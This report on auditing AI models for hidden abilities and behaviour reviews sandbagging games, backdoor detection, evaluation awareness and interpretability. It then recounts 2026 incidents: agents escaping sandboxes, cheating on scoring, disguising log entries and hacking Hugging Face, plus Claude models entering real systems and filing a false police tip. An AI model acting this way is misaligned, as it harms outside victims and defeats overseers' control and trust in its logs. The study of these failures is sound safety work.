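To measure how much of a model's ability they are missing, examiners need a model whose full ability is already known. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore built models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the full performance without it. The tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, and explaining the mistake in a piece of code.

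Light training was surprisingly good at recovering hidden performance. When the task required a long answer, one good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains so little information. Training on one type of problem also unlocked other types, even those with different passwords. If nobody could supply good examples but the researchers could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning often worked too.

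This is encouraging for a regulator who can train the model or require the developer to do so, but the training didn't work equally well on every task. On the task of explaining mistakes, training on worked examples never brought the model up to its full performance. Training on poor examples recovered less of the model's performance on every task, however many examples there were. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the examples. Barnett and Thiergart make the same objection about new kinds of cyberattack, since nobody can write a worked example of an attack that nobody has discovered. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem, because it is often easier to recognise a successful attack than to invent one, but the model must first happen to succeed before training can reward it.

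### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group of researchers plants a property in a model and another group, which doesn't know what it is, has to find it. Anthropic ran one of the first on a language model in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of doing whatever it predicted the systems scoring its answers would reward, whether or not users wanted it. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong. Three succeeded, all with access to the weights and the training data. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its replies, as most outside examiners do. The result was a success for auditing, but the teams knew there was something to find, and none had to determine that a model had no hidden objective.

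The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set a harder problem in its auditing game on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. Developers already treat sandbagging as a possible reason for a low score, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report on how companies test their models, lists it alongside refusals as something examiners should rule out. In AISI's game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models sandbagged.

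The blue team had the weights, the test records, and a small model known to be innocent for comparison. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could use prompts, transcripts and probes, but could not train the models. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could train them. Its stated confidence that each model was sandbagging was as follows:

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
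|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two it should have stopped. Its confidence figures are probably exaggerated, because a sandbagging model counted as caught only if the team was at least 90% confident. Still, the team erred in both directions, so it would not obviously have done better by being more cautious or more suspicious.

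Some of the false alarms came from harmless quirks, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer, that the red team had given two of the innocent models. These quirks looked suspicious to the blue team and to the AI tools that read transcripts for it. Another false alarm was Yew, which was in effect a copy of the small model that the blue team already knew to be innocent. The blue team expected Yew to be more capable, so it took ordinary mistakes as evidence of sandbagging.

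Training on a single worked example was the best method in the game. It raised Cedar's scores so much that the blue team reversed its verdict. The team ran out of time to try it on the one test where Oak sandbagged, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score there by 35 percentage points. But it also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, though Baobab was hiding nothing. So an examiner who sees a score rise can't easily tell whether the training uncovered an ability the model was hiding or taught it a new one.

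Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. This seems sensible for regulators too. A regulator who wants to know how capable a model is needs its score after training, and doesn't have to establish whether the model deliberately underperformed earlier.

The game involved only one blue team and a few models, so it can't provide reliable error rates. In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models in 40 person-hours and wrongly flagged none of the three that weren't sandbagging. Examiners' success depends on how hard somebody has tried to mislead them.

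### Automated audits in 2026

Human audits are slow, and people can't repeat one after they have learned the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human examiners with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, making up citations or favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

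With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best additional tool, a second AI model that produced many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest. The groups had the same planted behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained them.

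Ten guesses is generous, and the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because all 56 models had something to find. Another experiment suggests that false alarms could be common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind AI auditor read up to 50 answers from a model and either described its hidden quirk or concluded that it had none. One of the models was an ordinary Llama model with nothing planted in it. When the prompt forbade this model to deny having a goal, the auditor concluded that it had no quirk only 8% of the time, and usually reported a goal the model had made up, maximising user engagement. With two other prompts, the auditor concluded that it had no quirk about half the time.

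Asking a model whether it sandbags is also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly confessed on three and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on six, while three models from other families answered every question correctly.

Examiners can also look for sandbagging in the pattern of a model's scores. A genuinely weak model tends to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, so a model that fails easy questions while solving hard ones is suspicious. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) turns this into a statistical check. When set to wrongly flag 10% of 171 genuine models, the check caught 10 of 11 runs in which a model underperformed on selected questions, but only 2 of 11 in which it underperformed uniformly. The second rate is hardly better than the false alarm rate, as expected, since a model that does uniformly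 worse looks much like a genuinely weaker one.

If sandbagging is rare, even the better of those results would leave a regulator with mostly false alarms.

### Searching for backdoors

The largest set of blind tests comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019. A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Research teams wrote programs to detect backdoored models, and government testers ran these programs on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has similar models for comparison. Trigger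 inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, takes much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models got larger.

The testers scored detectors by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In a 2024 round with language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1. The testers later tried these detectors on 12 more models, which they had left out of the official test because the backdoors did not meet its entry rules. Scores on these models varied widely, and the lowest was close to 0.5.

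Twelve models is a small sample, and the results of an earlier round were more reassuring. On models built to answer questions about a text, a similar change reduced the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05. But Reese and colleagues report that overfitting was a constant challenge. Detectors fitted the models in one round too closely and needed a lot of new work before they were useful on another kind of model. The programme also covered only models with up to about seven billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. The programme's executive summary calls traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase.

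The teams also kept finding backdoors that nobody had planted. For example, an image classifier might learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut much like a deliberate trigger. Such flaws caused many of the false alarms. They are errors if a regulator is looking only for sabotage, but a regulator checking whether the model is safe to use would want to find them.

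### Models that recognise tests

Language models often notice when they are being tested, a problem that examiners of aircraft engines don't have. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this evaluation awareness by having 12 models classify records as tests or real use. The 413 test records and 333 real-use records came from both chats and longer agent sessions. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

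Such measurements are easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues found that every judge rated conversations produced by Claude models as more realistic than those from GPT or Gemini models. A benchmark that took its real conversations from one company's product could therefore rank the judges in the wrong order. The wording of the questions also matters, because a set that worked well for one model could make another look much less aware than it was.

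This benchmark measures a capability, because the researchers ask the models outright. A model's tendency to wonder about being tested when nobody has raised the subject is a propensity, and examiners usually estimate it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. Anthropic found that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) quotes AISI's figures for two successive Claude models. When AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests as tests, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An examiner who read only the reasoning would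 have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

AISI's question may have made the models think of a test, so 45.5% isn't necessarily the share they had recognised at the time. Results that look reassuring are uncertain for the same reason. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 answers from each of six open-weight models to questions from an honesty test, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model had recognised the test. The models may still have noticed it without mentioning it.

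Researchers also disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and others in which this had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, since Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse in a test because it has realised that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

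*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that test results remain informative, but that examiners should narrow the claims they base on them. This seems right given this evidence. For example, if a model behaves well in tests it could easily recognise, that supports a claim only about its behaviour in such tests. To make a claim about ordinary use, a regulator would need evidence that the model could not tell tests from ordinary use, or that it behaved the same way when it could.

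### Reading the model's internals

An examiner who could read a model's internal activity would not have to rely on its behaviour. In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared reading a model's internals to an MRI scan and hoped that by 2027 such methods would reliably detect most problems in a model. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued a few weeks later that they would not reliably find deceptive AI, mainly because the methods make errors and researchers can't be sure they haven't missed something. Nanda still wanted them as one layer of defence among several.

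AISI's game gives some support to both of them. The blue team trained probes to separate honest from dishonest statements. The probes gave clearly raised readings for Cedar across many tests, while most of the team's other evidence suggested that Cedar was innocent. The team would have done somewhat better in the first phase if it had trusted the probes. But the probes also responded to Baobab's harmless habit of using double negatives, and they failed on Oak. The team had no good way to tell a correct reading from a false one. The probes were also less independent of the behavioural tests than one would like, because Baobab's quirks misled the examiners in both.

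In *AuditBench*, tools for reading a model's internals helped modestly on some models. On the easiest group, five such tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models that researchers had trained more thoroughly not to confess, they lowered it by almost four percentage points, partly because they produced so much irrelevant material that the agent followed false leads. Occasionally they helped a lot. For a model with a planted bias against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into more interpretable parts, raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. But two of the prompting tools found the same bias 15 times in 16.

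Donnelly and colleagues tested whether such methods can detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention. They needed a model whose recognition of tests was visible to them but not to the methods, so they trained one to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it took a question for a test. They then used three methods to predict the symbol from the model's earlier internal activity. The best versions of the three methods had median AUCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 across four sets of questions, and on one set all three were close to guessing.

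The symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared in almost every answer to a standard multiple-choice exam and, as it should, almost never when the prompt stated that there was no test. But it hardly ever appeared in tool-use tasks, even when the prompt stated that the task was a test. Some of the methods' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the label. The experiment also covers only one 27-billion-parameter model, and the methods had been fitted to an earlier version of it.

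So far the evidence fits Nanda's view better. Researchers have had their best results when they knew what to look for. In TrojAI, probes recognised some backdoors in language models almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.998. But the probes were trained on examples that contained the trigger, and an inspector would have such examples only after finding the backdoor.

### From planted properties to unplanned ones

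Nearly all this evidence comes from properties that researchers planted, because they can't score an examiner without knowing the right answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that the right answer is often unknown for misalignment that arises naturally. A regulator would mostly be looking for properties that nobody intended, such as a tendency to cheat learned from flawed reinforcement learning.

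Planted properties may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Researchers usually plant a property in a short final stage of training on a narrow set of examples, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's internal activity. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely. Examiners in these experiments also know roughly what they are looking for, and that it probably exists.

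Planted behaviors may be harder to find than ones that arise on their own, as Taylor and colleagues suggest for sandbagging. Their red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that came to sandbag on its own might have to reason about it in writing, where a monitor could read it. But it might also adapt to the examiners' methods, which the planted models could not do.

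An audit's success rate also depends partly on how researchers built the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that gave clinical answers and had an AI agent look for the biases. Audits were more successful on models that mentioned their bias more often, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Nobody can therefore convert AuditBench's 58% into the probability of finding an unplanned behaviour in a frontier model.

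Failures in these experiments are more informative than successes. If examiners can't find a property planted with ordinary training methods, a dishonest developer could plant one the same way, so a regulator can't rely on the examiners' method to catch it. Success is weaker evidence that a method is reliable, because it might depend on traces that an unplanned property wouldn't leave. TrojAI provides some evidence that methods carry over to unplanned properties, since detectors developed to find deliberate backdoors also found accidental ones. But those accidental backdoors were simple flaws in how a model classifies its inputs, which are very different from a hidden goal.

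### From test scores to harm

Even when examiners have measured a model's abilities correctly, they still need to know how much harm someone could do with them. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways companies assess this. They can compare the new model with an older one that proved safe enough, test whether it removes a particular obstacle that experts think holds attackers back, or have people act out a large part of the threat with and without the model. The third is the most direct and the most expensive.

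The largest public experiment of this kind is a randomised trial in biology. Language models already outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, raising fears that they could help novices make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants spent eight weeks in summer 2025 in a real laboratory, working with harmless materials on tasks that together model the production of a virus. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

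Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice would struggle to notice.

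The trial does not show that the models gave no help, because its failure to detect an effect, too, may reflect a weak test. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about a quarter of the success rate in the group without AI to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, so Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes than they got.

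The other results lean towards a modest benefit. When growing cells, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

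The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help a novice in a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about experts, who can spot a wrong answer, or about people with more practice using AI. Hong and colleagues advise against using it to estimate the worst case. They published it in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then all three companies had released more capable models.

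## Cases in which abilities or dangerous behaviour were found late

Real cases show more clearly than blind experiments how people find properties that nobody intended, because in the experiments researchers plant the properties that examiners look for. In several of these cases, the evidence was available for weeks or months, in a finished model or in a company's own logs, before anyone understood it.

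### Two early misjudgements

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Over the next nine months it released larger and larger versions while watching for misuse, and it published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of any. The caution probably didn't prevent the harm OpenAI feared, since two computer science graduates had published a replica in August and little came of it. OpenAI had a fair idea of what GPT-2 could do but overestimated how much damage people would do with it, so this was a false positive, though one with few bad consequences.

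People underestimated GPT-3's ability to reason. OpenAI described the model in May 2020. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solve many more word problems if the prompt contains examples with the working written out. A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. OpenAI had trained that version further since 2020, so the original model may have gained less. But some users had noticed in the summer of 2020 that GPT-3 did better at arithmetic when they asked it to show its working. Researchers didn't study this systematically until well over a year later. Any earlier test of GPT-3's reasoning would have underestimated it because testers didn't know how to elicit the ability, although nobody had hidden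 it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that only selected technology and cybersecurity companies got access, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks.

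*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. An inspector who had searched the training plan for security tasks would have found none. The connection is easy to see in hindsight, because a programmer who understands code well enough to repair a flaw can usually exploit one too. This explains why the model's hacking ability rose, but not why it rose so much at this point.

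The UK's AISI found in its own tests that Mythos Preview was a step up over earlier models, though models were already improving rapidly. Two years before, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when AISI directed it to. Anyone extrapolating AISI's earlier results would have expected a model better at hacking in 2026, so the surprise was the size and timing of the improvement.

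Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), describes what the company found in a month of testing. Anthropic learned how dangerous the model could be after creating it but before releasing it, so the tests gave the company a reason to restrict access while it still could. A regulator who had to decide before training would have had much less evidence. The decision to restrict access had better support than OpenAI's 2019 decision about GPT-2, because Anthropic and AISI had seen the model carry out attacks, whereas OpenAI was guessing how people might use convincing text.

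### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Mythos Preview also exposed a limit in METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of capability. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

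The interval was so wide because the hardest tasks in METR's collection took people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of them. To set an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR then put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most its tasks could measure. METR could tell that the model was strong, but not whether it was slightly or vastly better than its predecessor.

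METR could add longer tasks. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long a task takes, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. AI companies could easily afford that, but METR would also need experienced programmers willing to leave their jobs for a month. A regulator whose rule set a threshold of, say, 40 hours would have had no way to apply it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

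In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had relaxed its product safeguards to see the models' full ability and was relying on an isolated environment to contain them. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates it to 11 July and reports that the company shut the intruders out two days later. On 16 July, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reported that an autonomous AI system had run the whole intrusion and had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It did not know whose AI was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

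OpenAI's security team received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a longer account published on 26 August, traces the behaviour back to the spring. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents, although the agents were supposed to be working separately. On 26 May, an agent gained internet access that OpenAI had not given it.

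An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. In early July, the agents' activity brought down part of OpenAI's infrastructure. The people who handled the outage did not know how significant the earlier observations were, so they repaired the system and testing resumed. The alert that exposed the problem came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Somebody had already seen the warning signs, but word of them had not reached the people who could have stopped the runs, so a better test would not have helped much.

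Even after OpenAI disclosed the incident, its size and causes were unclear. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI researching METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that their investigation found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face. People had assumed that one or two agents were involved.

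OpenAI's explanation also changed. In July it thought the models had broken in to get the answers to their test. By August it had found that most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They carried on because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had solved the tasks. It didn't, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. The later explanation suggests that protecting the answers better would not have prevented the attack, whereas the earlier one suggested it would.

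Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That left out the next six days, when the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The investigators also found that some agents had disguised one action as another in their logs. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, but they could also have fooled a person reading the logs.

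### Whether OpenAI could have known sooner

OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible, and found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment and communicated without permission as the run went on. Someone who knew what to look for could therefore have seen this propensity during training. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring, in which AI systems read the agents' written reasoning, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

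That figure deserves some scepticism, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident, so their results cannot show what an alert developer would have caught in June. Better evidence is that OpenAI was already monitoring many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests, where the agents had the fewest safeguards.

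A test of OpenAI's finished products would have missed most of the problem, because the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Agents also behaved differently from one another, even though they all had the same weights. Some read the others' messages, concluded that the project was unethical and took no part. An examiner who watched only one of these agents could have been reassured about the model.

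Commercial AI providers' safeguards also produced a false positive during the incident. They blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model instead, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

### Anthropic searches its own records

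OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether its models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

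Anthropic had expected these tests to run without internet access and had told the models so, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests. In the most serious incident, Claude accessed several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic tried to contact all three organisations and reached two, neither of which had noticed anything.

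The review missed a fourth incident, a January run involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting records for METR, among a set of runs that the first search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring about the kind of break-ins Anthropic was looking for, but less informative about misconduct that does not involve the internet.

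In these incidents, the models mostly mistook real systems for part of a simulation. Examiners usually worry about the opposite, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. In July, Anthropic considered the models' belief arguably reasonable and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

Some of the evidence already counted against that view. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had probably reached a real company and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 recognised early that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks read 2026. A newer research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic was right not to conclude that newer models behave better, because the evidence covered only three models, each in a different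 situation.

Anthropic later tested the explanation by editing the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the situation was real. The model still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, so a mistaken belief was at most part of the cause. By September, Anthropic was calling the models' actions misaligned. It also pointed out that the models had kept to their assigned exercises, had not worked with other agents and had never tried to conceal what they did, all of which distinguishes them from OpenAI's agents.

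In August, AISI, an outside examiner, reported a further case from tests in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%) and affected real people and organisations. In Anthropic's own review, 6 of 141,006 runs led to a break-in. The two rates are not comparable, because the model had internet access in every AISI run, while many of Anthropic's runs may never have offered the opportunity. A company's count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how often its models had a chance to cause one.

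### A second escape, and a false tip to the police

According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, OpenAI slowed down because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest level of concern about hacking. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning and strengthened the isolation of its research systems.

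On 20 September, weeks after containment was improved, another research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the network traffic filter and that the kill switch failed. OpenAI reacted far faster than it had in the summer. It stopped training and testing its most capable models the same day and resumed on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a policy of keeping models in sandboxes during research and monitoring them closely once staff use them.

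During the pause, OpenAI also caught a problem before release and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had also contributed to the July break-in, when agents kept working on tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

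Less dramatic behaviour can take longer to become known. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, the model filled in a form stating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

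Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published this case and others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had also exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and reached data that was behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the impact minimal and describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given.

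Haiku 4.5 was a small model from 2025, and filling in a web form takes no rare ability. The false tip depended on the model's tendency to submit the form and on the fact that it was working on real websites, so better measurement of its capabilities would not have predicted it.

The delays in these cases varied enormously:

| Incident in 2026 | Start | Who recognised it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
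| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January | Anthropic, August | About seven months |
| Three more Claude models enter outside systems | April onwards | Anthropic, 24 July | Up to nearly four months |
| OpenAI's agents gain internet access | 26 May | OpenAI's security team, 19 July | 54 days |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Two days at most |
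| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | 18 July | Philadelphia police, told by Anthropic on 7 October | 81 days |
| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | 20 September | OpenAI, 20 September | Less than a day |

The two quickest discoveries were made by a company that was watching for intruders and by one that had recently had a scandal. The slowest discoveries came from records that nobody had a particular reason to read.

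### Measuring the risk after the incidents

The incidents came from companies' own tests, usually with safeguards removed, so they do not show how dangerous the companies' models are overall. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months under its own safety policy.

If such a report finds the risk low because the models' capabilities are limited, that finding holds only until the models become capable enough to be dangerous. The case for safety would then depend on detecting when that happens, which is becoming harder. In April, METR's own tasks could no longer put an upper limit on the capabilities of the best models.

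Propensity is easier to measure once examiners know which tendency worries them. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure while it works on hacking tasks, and the hundredfold difference comes from that test. The company is also training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible, and the same test could help show whether this works. But OpenAI designed the test after it knew what to look for, so a good result would provide little evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

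### How far to generalise from the surprises

These cases are a biased sample, because the press reports unexpected abilities but rarely correct forecasts. OpenAI's accurate prediction of GPT-4's loss, for example, attracted far less attention than any of the incidents above. Many models have presumably been tested and released without anyone finding something important that the developers had missed. Dividing the number of surprises by the number of famous models would therefore not give a valid failure rate.

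The bias also runs in the other direction, because companies learn only about the incidents they look for and do not publish all of those. Anthropic found four break-ins because a rival's disclosure prompted it to search. Developers that have published nothing may not have searched. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, it had described another case, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. A table of published incidents therefore makes the most open companies look worse.

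Still, a few cases are enough to refute the general claim that a competent developer will know what its models can do and tend to do before they affect anyone else. In the summer of 2026, two of the best-resourced developers in the world found out only afterwards that their models had entered other organisations' systems, and one of them found out after the victim did.

People did find these problems, even if only after the fact. Hugging Face expelled the intruders in two days, the false tip reached nobody, and both developers changed how they run their tests. Aviation and medicine also rely heavily on learning from accidents, but this works only when the first accident is survivable and leaves a reliable record. In these cases the harm was limited, and investigators could read the models' reasoning and most of their actions. More capable models make a survivable first accident less likely,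 and agents that disguise entries in their own logs, as some of OpenAI's did, make the record less reliable.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine the motives behind the behaviour and how training produced them. If the logs also recorded how many runs gave a model the opportunity to misbehave, a regulator could begin to calculate how often models misbehave when they have the chance.

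## How laws decide which models to cover, and what compute thresholds have missed

In the incidents of 2026, companies learned what their models would do only after the models had done it. But a law has to specify in advance which systems and companies it covers. Legislators have no reliable test of capability or danger to write into a statute, so most have used the amount of computation used in training. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of the year's most capable models were trained with less computation than the threshold in American law.

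### Defining AI for a statute

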